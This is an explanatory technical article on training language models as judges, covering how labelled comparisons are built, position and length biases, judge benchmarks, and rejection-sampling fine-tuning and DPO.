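# Training Language Models as Judges with Preference Optimisation and Rejection-Sampling Fine-Tuning

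## What a generative judge is and why it is trained

A generative judge is a large language model (LLM) that reads answers written by other LLMs, writes an assessment of them and ends with a verdict. Researchers also call it a generative reward model or an LLM judge. Developers use judges because they often need to decide which of two answers is better many thousands of times, and paying people to do it is slow and expensive. Any capable chat model can act as a judge when instructed to, but developers can also train a model for the job. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains the judge on those of its own judgments that reached the right verdict. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of judgments, one right and one wrong.

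### One comparison and its judgment

*Generative Reward Models* by Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) gives an example from a judge they trained with DPO. A user asks for the names of two animal species that live in the ocean. Assistant A answers only "Dolphin and shark". Assistant B replies that common ocean animals include sharks, whales and dolphins. The judge wrote, in substance, that B's answer is more detailed, but that A's suits the request better because the user asked for two species and B named three. It ended with its verdict, the letter A.

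The prompt is the user's request, and a comparison is the prompt together with two candidate answers. The judge outputs a judgment, which consists of a rationale (its reasoning) and a verdict (the closing letter). A separate label records which answer is better, and it may come from a person, a checkable answer or another model.

Mahan and colleagues treat A as the right choice, so this judgment matches the label. An untrained judge given the same comparison assessed helpfulness, accuracy, depth and other criteria, repeatedly mentioned the extra detail in B, and chose B. One could dispute the label, since a user who wants two names can take them from a list of three. Labels like this reflect somebody's view of what matters in an answer, and a judge trained on them learns to apply that view.

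### A score or a text

The older kind of reward model writes nothing. To build a scalar reward model, developers take a language model and add an output layer that turns a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ into one number, $r(x,y)$. They train it on labelled comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry formula of 1952 to connect scores with preferences:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

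The left-hand side is the probability that answer $y_1$ beats answer $y_2$. Training lowers $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^{+})-r(x,y^{-})\big)$, where $y^{+}$ is the answer the label favours and $y^{-}$ is the other. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

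A reward model can give correct and incorrect answers nearly the same score. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports one public reward model's scores for three explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which mentions quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the sentence wrong, but it still scored 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66. Under the formula, the correct sentence has a 50.2% chance of beating the shorter wrong one and a 45.5% chance of beating the longer one, and a reader can't tell why from the scores.

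A generative judge $\pi$ in the pairwise format reads the prompt and both answers together. The probability that it writes a rationale $z$ and then a verdict $v$ is

$$\pi(z,v \mid x,y_1,y_2) = \pi(z \mid x,y_1,y_2)\;\pi(v \mid x,y_1,y_2,z)$$

The verdict depends on the rationale the judge has just written, so a second sample with a different rationale may end in a different verdict. Nobody can compute the judge's overall probability of choosing A, because that would mean summing over every rationale it could write. In practice, researchers sample several judgments and count the verdicts; Mahan and colleagues took a majority vote of 32 judgments.

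A generative judge uses far more computation to write its judgement than a scalar model uses to produce a single score, but developers can read the rationale and change the criteria by rewriting the instructions. The scalar model has the advantage of scoring each answer alone, so the order of the two answers cannot affect the result.

### Formats and uses

Pairwise comparison is one format among several. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, trained judges that also rate a single answer from 1 to 5, decide whether an answer is correct (with or without a reference answer), and find the faulty steps in a worked solution. In each format, the judge's output ends with a short verdict that a program can compare with a label, and the training methods require little else.

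Judges score benchmarks in place of human raters, pick the best of several answers a model has given to the same question, and supply the reward when developers train another model. Their errors do the most damage in training. A bias towards long answers distorts the ranking when a judge scores a benchmark, but when the judge supplies the reward, the model being trained learns to write long answers.

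### Why a good prompt may not be enough

A widely used judge prompt from MT-Bench, a 2023 chat benchmark, tells the model to avoid position bias, ignore length and be as objective as possible. Such instructions have not eliminated these problems.

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour the answer in a particular position, first or second, regardless of content. Its strength varies from judge to judge, and its direction can vary within one judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which tested it on a set of text summaries, the same model favoured the second. Its response changed with the order of the summaries in 329 comparisons, and it chose whichever came second in 273 of these and whichever came first in 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever came second in 794 of 908 such comparisons, while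 DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 and split them more evenly. The newest judges may have less position bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found none above its threshold in five LLM judges from 2026, though all five showed verbosity bias, as their verdicts shifted when an answer became wordier.

Length bias is harder to measure, because longer answers often are better. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses two tests to separate a preference for length from a preference for quality. In one, the longer answer adds elaboration but no new facts, so a judge of quality should call a tie or favour the shorter answer. In the other, the shorter answer is a truncated version of the longer, so the longer one is more complete. Three of the judges picked the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time, so they could recognise quality. They also favoured the padded answers, with bias scores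 from +0.24 to +0.44, where zero means no bias. Scalar reward models are no safer. Liu and colleagues found that a leading 2024 model chose correctly only 46.6% of the time when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, which is worse than chance.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. Counting how often a model votes for itself does not measure this bias, because a strong model's answers may deserve the votes. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) therefore compares the rank an answer gets from the model that wrote it with the rank the same answer gets from other judges. The bias may have little to do with authorship, since *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that judges favour low-perplexity text in general, meaning text close to what they would have written themselves.

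A judge free of all three biases could still disagree with the labels its developer cares about. Mahan and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to judge held-out comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general requests. It matched the labels 52.25% of the time when it answered straight away and 67.75% when it reasoned first. Scalar reward models trained on UltraFeedback reached 73–74%. On a second dataset, covering maths, code and logic, the untrained judge scored 68.8% and the scalar models about 94%.

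Much of that lead came from familiarity with the dataset, though. On reasoning comparisons from a separate benchmark, the Bradley-Terry model trained on the maths and code data did worse than chance, while the untrained judge scored 76.6%. Lambert still describes generative judges as tending to trail scalar models on tests of reward models, which fits the results on familiar data. The results on unfamiliar data explain why researchers still work on generative judges. They hope training will make the judge agree more closely with the labels while preserving its ability to judge a broad range of data.

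### Training on text

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. An output of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36 and log-probability −1.02. For a judgment of several hundred tokens, the product of the probabilities would be too small to compute with.

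Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts a model so that the log-probability of given example outputs goes up. For a judge, the input is the instructions plus the comparison, the output is the judgment, and the quantity to minimise is

$$-\log \pi(z \mid x,y_1,y_2) - \log \pi(v \mid x,y_1,y_2,z)$$

The SFT loss excludes the input tokens, because the judge is not being trained to write users' questions. It weights every token of the judgment equally, so if a judgment has 200 tokens and the last is the verdict, 199 of the 200 loss terms concern the wording of the rationale. SFT trains the judge to imitate the whole text, and the only information about which verdicts are right comes from the choice of texts to imitate.

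Comparisons usually come with a verdict label but no rationale to learn from, as Xu and colleagues note, so either a teacher, usually a stronger model, or the judge itself has to write the judgments used for training. Text sampled from the model being trained is called on-policy, and text from any other source is off-policy. A judge trained on a teacher's text learns to continue from sentences it would seldom write, but when it works alone it has to continue from its own. Xu and colleagues give this mismatch as a reason to do without a teacher, and Mahan and colleagues suspect it is why some of their judges did poorly on unfamiliar data. Text can also be more or less on-policy, since each update moves the model a little away from the version that produced the earlier samples.

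### Pairs of answers and pairs of judgments

People, programs or models label comparisons, each of which contains two answers. To train a judge with DPO, developers use judgment pairs, each of which contains two judgments of the same comparison. Comparisons and judgment pairs are easy to confuse because DPO for ordinary chat models uses pairs of answers.

Suppose that one judge, sampled twice on the ocean comparison, wrote both of the judgments above, the one ending in A and the one ending in B. The label says A. A program can then mark the first judgment as chosen and the second as rejected, although no person has looked at either. DPO raises the probability of the chosen judgment relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen reference model. The same labelled comparison can serve three kinds of training:

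| Model in training | What it reads | Favoured in training | Set against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | The request and one answer at a time | A high score for "Dolphin and shark" | A high score for the list of three |
| Chat model, with DPO | The request | Writing "Dolphin and shark" | Writing the list of three |
| Judge, with DPO | The request and both answers | Writing the judgment that ends in A | Writing the judgment that ends in B |

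The label shows only whether a judgment's final verdict is correct, so a judgment that reaches that verdict through bad reasoning or luck is still used as a chosen example.

### How researchers score a judge

Four benchmarks recur in the research on judges.

- RewardBench, by Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), measures how often a model prefers the verified better answer in chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning, with chance at 50%. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built a successor from new human prompts, on which models score about 20 points lower.
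- JudgeBench, by Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), measures whether a judge can tell a correct answer from a subtly wrong one in 350 comparisons on knowledge, reasoning, maths and code. One model wrote both answers in each, so style gives little away.
- RM-Bench measures sensitivity to small errors of content and resistance to length and formatting.
- PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations), by Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, measures agreement with 16,038 human votes and with checkable correctness. Frick and colleagues also trained language models with several reward models to see which scores predicted a good result.

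JudgeBench presents each comparison twice, with the answers swapped the second time, to guard against position bias. Consistent accuracy is the share of comparisons that the judge gets right in both orders. A judge that guesses at random scores 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. A judge that always picks the first answer scores zero, though its ordinary accuracy would be 50% if the answers came in random order. A score below 25%, such as the 21.1% that Xu and colleagues list for one trained judge on JudgeBench, suggests that many of the verdicts depended on the order of the answers. Where a judge may declare a tie, Tan and colleagues count a win for one answer plus a tie as a win for that answer, and treat two ties or two conflicting verdicts as wrong.

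A judge can give the same verdict when the two answers are swapped and still be wrong. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) reports that, for four judges, the verdict matched the JudgeBench label on only 60–69% of the comparisons where swapping the answers did not change the outcome. Where swapping did change the outcome, the verdict in the original order matched the label on 47–51% of comparisons. A figure near 50% is almost inevitable there, because exactly one of two opposite verdicts is correct.

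Results on JudgeBench also complicate the case for training. Xu and colleagues list GPT-5, a general model that OpenAI released in 2025, at 84.9% consistent accuracy, while the best dedicated judge in their table reached 64.3%. A developer who can afford a frontier model for every comparison may well do better by prompting it than by training a small judge. Training looks more attractive when the judge must be small and fast enough to check every sample in a training run or sort through many candidate answers. It also looks more attractive when the labels express a standard that general models do not already follow.

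## Collecting or making the comparisons to be judged

Training a judge starts with labelled comparisons. Developers can pay people to label them, have a model label them, or construct the two answers so that they know in advance which is better. Each method produces some wrong labels, and the later steps of training do little to correct them. Suppose a good judge picks the better answer nine times out of ten. If it judges a mislabelled comparison 15 times, there is a 79% chance ($1-0.9^{15}$) that at least one judgment agrees with the wrong label. Rejection sampling would then keep that judgment as correct.

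### Labels from people

Human annotators either choose between two answers or rate each one separately, and ratings need a further rule before they become a label. HelpSteer2, an Nvidia dataset with about 10,000 annotations, contains ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. To train a judge on it, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, used a weighted total that Nvidia recommends:

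$$s = 0.65\,\text{helpfulness} + 0.8\,\text{correctness} + 0.45\,\text{coherence} + 0.55\,\text{complexity} - 0.4\,\text{verbosity}$$

The label goes to the answer with the higher weighted total. Suppose two answers both get 4 for correctness, 4 for coherence and 2 for complexity. The first gets 3 for helpfulness and 1 for verbosity, while the second gets 4 for helpfulness and 3 for verbosity. The first wins by 7.65 to 7.5, although the annotators found the second more helpful. An unweighted sum would favour the second by 17 to 14. The labels therefore reflect the judgement of whoever chose the weights as well as that of the annotators.

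Human labels also go out of date, because newer models write answers unlike the ones the annotators compared. Xu and colleagues trained FARE, a family of judges, on 2.5 million samples. About 1.4 million came from existing datasets, mostly from 2024 or later, with labels from people or frontier models. They wrote judging instructions for each dataset, following the annotators' own guidance where they could find it. In a safety dataset, the better answer may be a refusal, and that label would seem wrong under instructions to reward only helpfulness.

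### Labels from a model

A model can label comparisons far more cheaply than people can. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) sampled one model twice to get two candidate answers, then had a separate judge, Qwen3-32B, compare them 32 times. The paper used the majority verdict as the label and removed ties.

Repeated voting reduces the effect of chance on the label but cannot remove a bias, since a judge that favours long answers may favour them in all 32 votes. *Human or Synthetic?* also notes that a judge can agree with itself without reflecting human preferences. The paper therefore checks a judge against two authors' labels on 50 comparisons for each of two tasks. The judge agreed with each author about as often as the two agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but a sample of 50 leaves a margin of roughly ten percentage points either way, and the judge checked was gpt-oss-20b, the one used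 for evaluation, not the Qwen model that had labelled the training data.

The labelling prompt also affects which response is preferred. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) uses a prompt that lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and detail, and sometimes creativity, as criteria for Google's Gemini 3 Flash to consider. Under those criteria, the list of three ocean animals could well beat "Dolphin and shark" because it has more detail.

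Some researchers deliberately use one model as the final authority. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a "gold-standard" judge labels the training data for smaller judges and also evaluates the results. This gives the experiment a consistent target, but the evaluation cannot expose the gold-standard judge's own mistakes, because the smaller judges score well by reproducing them.

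### Answers graded against a known solution

When questions have checkable answers, developers can use an answer key to decide which of two responses is better. Xu and colleagues call their version generate-then-grade. They sampled up to 20 answers to each question and used the known solution to mark each answer right or wrong. A right answer and a wrong answer to the same question form a comparison in which the right answer is labelled better. Developers can also use the marked answers individually to train a judge to decide whether a single answer is correct.

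Suppose the question is by what percentage 16,200 exceeds 12,000, and the known answer is 35%. Of 20 sampled answers, 14 end in 35%. The other six end in 25.9%, the result of dividing the difference of 4,200 by 16,200 instead of 12,000. Pairing every right answer with every wrong one gives 14 × 6, or 84, possible comparisons. If all 20 answers had been right, or all 20 wrong, there would have been none.

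The existing datasets had few examples of checking single answers, little reasoning in their comparisons and none of the newest hard questions, so Xu and colleagues generated data to fill these gaps. They used 12 models from six families, ranging from small open models such as Ministral 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They also varied the prompt wording and the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

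A label based on an answer key is wrong if the key is wrong, or if the grading program rejects "0.35" because it expected "35%". A more common weakness may be that the key covers only the final answer. A solution that reaches the correct 35% through two errors that cancel out is still labelled better than one whose only mistake is in the last line. The key also can't rank two correct solutions when one is explained more clearly.

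When questions have no answer key, the most common answer can be treated as correct. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* to train judges that assess answers about images. They sampled 16 answers to each question, treated the most common as correct if at least five agreed, and paired it with a randomly chosen different answer. This method can label a common mistake as correct. Still, judges trained this way scored 8.6% and 9.5% higher in two benchmark categories than judges trained with the real answer key. Part of the gain came from having more comparisons left after filtering, but some of it remained when Lin and colleagues made the two training sets the same size.

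### A deliberately worse answer

Many requests have no answer key, so developers may produce one ordinary answer and one that they expect to be worse. The simplest way is to ask a model for a bad answer, but they can also ask it to damage a good one. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a model took a description of a city skyline with glass skyscrapers 40 to 50 storeys high and rewrote it as a quiet suburb with brick buildings 10 to 15 storeys high, keeping the style and length. Labelling the original as better relies on it being accurate. If the model misread the picture, both descriptions may be wrong, and an alteration could even correct an error.

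Wang and colleagues made the worse answer by altering the user's request. They gave a model the request and an ordinary answer to it, and asked for a modified request that was "highly relevant but not semantically identical". The model then wrote a good answer to the modified request, which served as the worse answer to the original.

Asked to name two animal species that live in the ocean, the model might first answer "Dolphin and shark". It might then change "the ocean" to "a pond" in the request and answer "Frog and newt". The second answer is accurate and well formed, so a judge cannot reject it for poor writing and has to check it against the original request. Nobody checks each comparison for changes that leave the second answer just as good as the first. If the model had changed "animal species" to "fish", for example, "Tuna and cod" would have suited the original request equally well,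 and the label preferring the first answer would mean nothing.

### Self-Taught Evaluators

Wang and colleagues, at Meta, published this construction in August 2024 as part of a complete training method without human preference labels. It ran as follows:

1. Mixtral 8x22B Instruct, an open model from the French company Mistral, sorted human-written requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, into categories. The researchers kept 20,582 requests that needed reasoning, because they expected these to be challenging.
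2. Mixtral wrote the ordinary answer, the altered request and the answer to it. A program put the two answers in random order.
3. A judge wrote 15 judgments of each comparison. A program kept one at random from those that matched the label, and dropped the comparison if none did.
4. The researchers balanced the number of judgments ending in A and in B, then fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct on them.
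5. The resulting judge wrote the judgments for the next round, but training started again from the original Llama model, known as the seed model.

Because of the restart, no judge inherits an earlier judge's weights, so a bad round can affect the next only through the judgments it supplies. Mixtral wrote the judgments for the first round, so the method did not rely entirely on self-generated judgments.

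The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, in per cent, for this method and for the same kind of judge trained on HelpSteer2's human labels.

| Training data | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (seed model) | 75.4 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| Altered instructions, round 1 | 83.9 | 98.3 | 69.0 | 85.7 | 82.6 |
| Altered instructions, round 5 | 88.3 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 |
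| HelpSteer2, round 1 | 85.6 | 96.9 | 70.0 | 88.8 | 86.7 |
| HelpSteer2, round 4 | 87.0 | 94.1 | 77.2 | 91.6 | 85.1 |

A majority vote over 32 judgments raised the score of the judge trained on synthetic data from 88.3 to 88.7. This put it level with the best reward models trained on labelled data in 2024, including a scalar model trained on HelpSteer2 that scored 88.8.

Synthetic data beat human labels by less than the scores of 88.3 and 85.6 suggest. Human labels gave the better judge after one round each, and synthetic data moved ahead only after more rounds, finishing 1.3 points above the best judge trained on HelpSteer2's human labels. The HelpSteer2 judge also remained better at reasoning, even though the synthetic data came entirely from reasoning requests. The gains were smaller on other tests. Agreement with people on MT-Bench rose from 77.8% to 78.9%, and accuracy in both answer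 orders on HelpSteer2's validation set rose from 56.5% to 60.6%.

The method also relied on people, even though it used no human preference labels. They wrote the requests, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the seed model must already be reasonably aligned with human preferences.

The researchers ran ablations, experiments that change one part of a method at a time. In one, they asked directly for a bad answer instead of altering the instruction, and the judge scored 80.7 instead of 83.8. The seed model scored 75.4, so most of the gain did not depend on altering the instruction, which added about three points.

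The kind of request mattered too. Training on WildChat reasoning requests gave an overall score of 83.5, while safety comparisons with human labels, maths problems with an answer key, and WildChat coding requests each gave between 79 and 80. Safety data produced the best safety score and maths data the best reasoning score. The reasoning requests raised the hard chat score from 58.9 to 70.6, while the other three sources lowered it slightly. Mixing the reasoning comparisons with HelpSteer2 in various proportions gave overall scores between 83.3 and 85.8, so the best mixtures barely beat HelpSteer2 alone.

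In another ablation, however, on-policy judgments produced a worse judge. The Llama judge scored 80.0 when trained on its own judgments of Mixtral's answers, but 83.9 when trained on Mixtral's judgments of the same kind of answers. Wang and colleagues report only one result for each combination, so this may not hold for other pairs of models.

One of the published training examples has a doubtful label. The user asks for the "difference in percentage between 16200 and 12000". Answer A gives a percentage difference of 35%, and answer B gives a percentage increase of 35%, with the same working. The judge gave both full marks for accuracy, relevance, clarity and use of the formula, then chose A because it used the term "percentage difference". B's wording is arguably more precise. Under grading with an answer key, both answers would have been correct and the pair would have produced no comparison,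 but here the judge was trained on a rationale that had to include some reason to prefer one.

### Errors inserted by a program

Developers can also write a program that inserts known errors into correct answers. This programmatic error injection works best where answers have a strict format. Xu and colleagues used it for tool calls, the formatted requests that a model sends to other software. They listed common mistakes, such as wrong argument types, missing or extra arguments, and malformed syntax, and inserted them into correct calls.

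If a user asks for the weather in Paris in metric units, the correct call is `get_weather(city="Paris", units="metric")`. A program can replace `"metric"` with the number 7, delete the city, add an argument the tool does not accept, or remove the closing bracket. Each change creates a comparison in which the original call is better, so no person or model has to judge it.

KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, extends the idea to sequences of tool calls. A program might swap one tool's name for another's, insert a call to a tool that does not exist, alter a result or cut the sequence off halfway. For ordinary text, the program drops or reorders sentences, changes numbers, removes names or repeats sentences as padding. KC built these comparisons to test judges, but they could also serve as training data.

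The labels are correct only if every change makes the answer worse. KC designed the changes to guarantee this, but there may be exceptions. A tool may ignore an extra argument, a deleted step may have been unnecessary, and cutting the last sentences of a rambling answer may improve it. A program that finds names only by their capital letters will find none in Arabic or Hindi, so the two answers will be identical. The method also covers only errors that somebody thought to program. KC notes that the changes leave out subtle factual errors and fluent invented details, which are among the errors that developers most need a judge to catch.

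### Choosing which comparisons to use

A comparison can be too easy to teach the judge much. Lin and colleagues avoided simply changing "The answer is A" to "The answer is D", because the wrong answer may then be obvious. If a comparison is too hard, the judge never reaches the right verdict, and rejection sampling discards the comparison. Lin and colleagues kept a comparison only if the judge chose correctly in both answer orders, which left 19% of the data at first and 43% by the fourth round. Such a strict filter probably removes many hard comparisons along with the mislabelled ones, so the early rounds train on comparisons the judge can already manage. Counting the comparisons kept in each category would show a developer where the training set has become too easy.

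Using several generators exposes the judge to different styles and mistakes. Xu and colleagues criticise the *Self-Taught Evaluators* recipe for relying on one fixed generator. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) reports that most judges trained on answers from today's models struggle with answers from newer models, but have less trouble with answers from older ones. A developer should therefore include answers from the models the judge will actually assess, and add new ones when those models change. However, if the better answers mostly come from GPT-4.1 and the worse ones from an 8B model, the judge can learn to recognise which model wrote an answer instead of assessing its quality. Pairing right and wrong answers from the same generator removes that clue.

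Developers need to balance labels after filtering as well as before. A judge might be right 90% of the time when the better answer comes first and 60% when it comes second. If developers sample one judgment per comparison and keep the correct ones, a set that began evenly split will end with 60% of its verdicts favouring the first answer, and fine-tuning on it would strengthen the bias. Wang and colleagues equalised the A and B verdicts after filtering. *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reused their altered-instruction recipe but presented every comparison in both orders instead of equalising verdicts. Balance alone does not guarantee an unbiased judge. The fifth-round judge of Wang and colleagues scored 91.1% on RewardBench when the better answer always came second and 85.5%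 when it always came first.

Finally, developers have to keep test material out of the training set. Public question collections make this difficult. Xu and colleagues, for example, trained on MATH problems, which also make up part of the PPE benchmark. They searched for n-grams (runs of consecutive words) shared by training and test prompts. This search catches copies, but it can miss reworded questions and doesn't exclude training data that closely resembles the test. Xu and colleagues also trained on preference pairs from When2Call, a dataset about when a model should use a tool, and tested on its separate test set. Their 8B judge's consistent accuracy on that test set rose from 59.7% to 80.3%, a gain about twice as large as on any of their other pairwise benchmarks. Some of that gain may reflect familiarity with the dataset.

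## Rejection-sampling fine-tuning: keeping judgments that reach the right verdict

Labelled comparisons rarely come with written judgments to train on. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the judge model writes the judgments, and the developer keeps those whose verdicts match the labels.

### The algorithm

The developer starts with a model that can already follow judging instructions, then proceeds as follows:

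1. Take a batch of labelled comparisons.
2. Have the current judge write $K$ judgments of each one.
3. Discard any judgment whose verdict contradicts the label, or in which the program can find no verdict.
4. Keep one or more of the remaining judgments of each comparison. If none remain, drop the comparison.
5. Fine-tune the judge on the kept judgments with the ordinary SFT loss.
6. Go back to step 1 with the new judge, and stop when the scores level off or the comparisons run out.

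Suppose the judge writes four judgments of the ocean comparison, where the label prefers "Dolphin and shark", and two of them reach the correct verdict, A. The program might keep one of those two at random and delete the other three.

Let $c$ stand for a comparison together with its instructions, $\ell(c)$ for its label, and $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of kept judgments. Fine-tuning then looks for the weights $\theta$ that maximise

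$$\sum_{(c,z,v)\in\mathcal{S}} \log \pi_\theta(z,v\mid c), \qquad \text{where } v=\ell(c) \text{ for every member of } \mathcal{S}$$

The idea goes back to *STaR* (2022), which used it to teach a language model to reason through problems. Zelikman and colleagues showed the model a few worked examples, had it write one rationale and answer per problem, and fine-tuned it on the rationales that led to the right answer. RAFT (Dong and colleagues, 2023) instead has a model write several outputs and ranks them with a separate reward model. Xu and colleagues point out that training a judge doesn't require this ranking, because a program can check the verdict against the label.

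### Why wrong judgments teach nothing

Rejection sampling looks like imitation, but it is also a simple form of reinforcement learning. Give a judgment a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. The expected reward is then the judge's accuracy:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{(z,v)\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid c)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{v=\ell(c)\}\big]$$

To increase $J$, one needs its gradient, the direction in which a small change of weights raises it fastest. Since $\nabla\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, the gradient is

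$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{(z,v)\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid c)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{v=\ell(c)\}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z,v\mid c)\big]$$

The gradient of the expected reward is called a policy gradient. A developer can estimate it by sampling judgments, multiplying the gradient of each one's log-probability by its reward, and averaging. The reward is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so only the kept judgments contribute, and the estimate equals the SFT gradient on them up to a constant factor. *STaR* makes the same argument about rationales in general.

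So if three of the four ocean judgments prefer B for its extra detail, the judge learns nothing specific about that mistake. Raising the probability of the judgment that chose A lowers the total probability of everything else the judge could write, but the loss doesn't specifically penalise the three wrong judgments. They may even become more likely if they share most of their wording with the correct one. DPO, by contrast, can use them as rejected examples.

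The two gradients match exactly only if the developer samples from the model being trained at a temperature of 1, keeps every judgment that reaches the right verdict, and takes a single gradient step before sampling again. In practice, developers take many steps on each batch, so the judgments become less on-policy with each step.

Keeping only one right judgment per comparison changes the objective as well. Let $p$ be the judge's chance of reaching the right verdict on $c$. Averaged over the right judgments, $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z,v\mid c)$ equals $\nabla\log p$, so the expected gradients from one comparison are

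$$\text{keep all: } Kp\,\nabla\log p = K\,\nabla p \qquad\qquad \text{keep one: } \big[1-(1-p)^K\big]\,\nabla\log p$$

Keeping every correct judgment trains the judge directly for accuracy, while keeping only one per comparison gives more weight to comparisons the judge usually gets wrong. This weight increases with $K$, the number of judgments sampled per comparison.

### Which comparisons survive

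The factor $1-(1-p)^K$ is the chance that at least one of $K$ judgments is right, which is also the chance that the comparison stays in the training set.

| Chance of a right verdict per attempt | K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 34% | 79% |
| 50% | 50% | 94% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 90% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

A judge might be right 10% of the time on each of 1,000 hard comparisons and half the time on each of 1,000 easier ones. If the developer samples $K=4$ judgments per comparison and keeps one correct judgment where there is one, about 344 hard comparisons and 938 easier ones remain, so the hard ones make up 27% of the training set. Keeping every correct judgment would lower their share to 17%, while keeping one with $K=15$ would raise it to 44%.

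Being right 10% of the time on a choice between two answers is much worse than chance. Something in these comparisons misleads the judge, perhaps a wrong answer that is more polished, and it probably has the most to learn from them. However, a larger $K$ also lets in more mislabelled comparisons and takes more computation.

A developer can also remove easy comparisons. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, did this for DeepSeek-GRM, a judge that writes its own criteria ("principles"), applies them to the answers and scores each from 1 to 10. They call the first stage of its training "rejective fine-tuning". They sampled three judgments of each comparison and rejected the wrong ones, but also dropped the comparison altogether if all three were right. A comparison therefore survives with probability

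$$1-p^3-(1-p)^3=3p(1-p)$$

This is 27% when $p$ is 0.1 or 0.9 and 75% when it is 0.5, so the filter is more likely to keep comparisons on which the model's verdict varies between samples.

The inconsistent verdicts came from DeepSeek-V2.5, though, while the model trained on its judgments was Google's Gemma-2-27B. A comparison that was too easy for DeepSeek may therefore have been useful for training Gemma. Because Gemma didn't generate the judgments, they were also off-policy, so the policy-gradient argument doesn't apply. The training is closer to imitating a teacher model's judgments after a program has removed the mistakes.

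Liu and colleagues trained on 186,000 filtered judgments mixed with 1.07 million general instruction examples. The resulting model averaged 68.8 over four benchmarks. It scored 66.1 without the filtered judgments and 63.3 without the general examples, so ordinary instruction data contributed more than the judgments did. Training began from a version of Gemma that had not yet learned to follow instructions, which helps explain the difference. This stage prepared the model for reinforcement learning, which raised the average to 69.9. When they skipped the filtered judgments before reinforcement learning, the average was 68.7.

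### Right verdicts from guesses

The filter checks only the verdict, not the rationale. A guess seldom matches the answer to a maths problem, but a judge choosing between two responses can guess right half the time.

Suppose a judge reasons soundly on 40% of comparisons and always gets those right. On the other 60%, it writes plausible reasoning but effectively guesses, so it gets half of them right. It reaches the right verdict on 40% + 30% = 70% of comparisons. Of the kept judgments, 40/70, or 57%, are sound. The other 43% are lucky guesses, and SFT trains the judge to imitate them just as closely.

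The developer could present each comparison in both orders and keep it only if both verdicts are right. When the judge guesses at random, it now has to guess right twice, which happens on 15% of all comparisons, so the share of kept comparisons with sound judgments rises to 40/55, or 73%. The training set is smaller, however, because 55% of comparisons survive instead of 70%.

The 73% figure assumes that a judge which reasons soundly about a comparison in one order also does so in the other. If each attempt were instead sound or unsound at random, a right verdict in the second order would be no evidence that the first rationale was sound, and the share would stay at 57%. The figure also assumes that the two guesses are independent. A judge that falls back on choosing the longer answer will choose the same one in both orders, so the second check removes nothing, and the share stays at 57%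 if the longer answer is better half the time. If the judge falls back on choosing the first answer, its guesses always fail the check, so all the kept judgments are sound.

Lucky guesses are also rarer when the judge has more verdicts to choose from. If it had to say which of ten steps in a solution contains the error, a guess would succeed one time in ten, and 40/46, or 87%, of the kept judgments would be sound without a second check.

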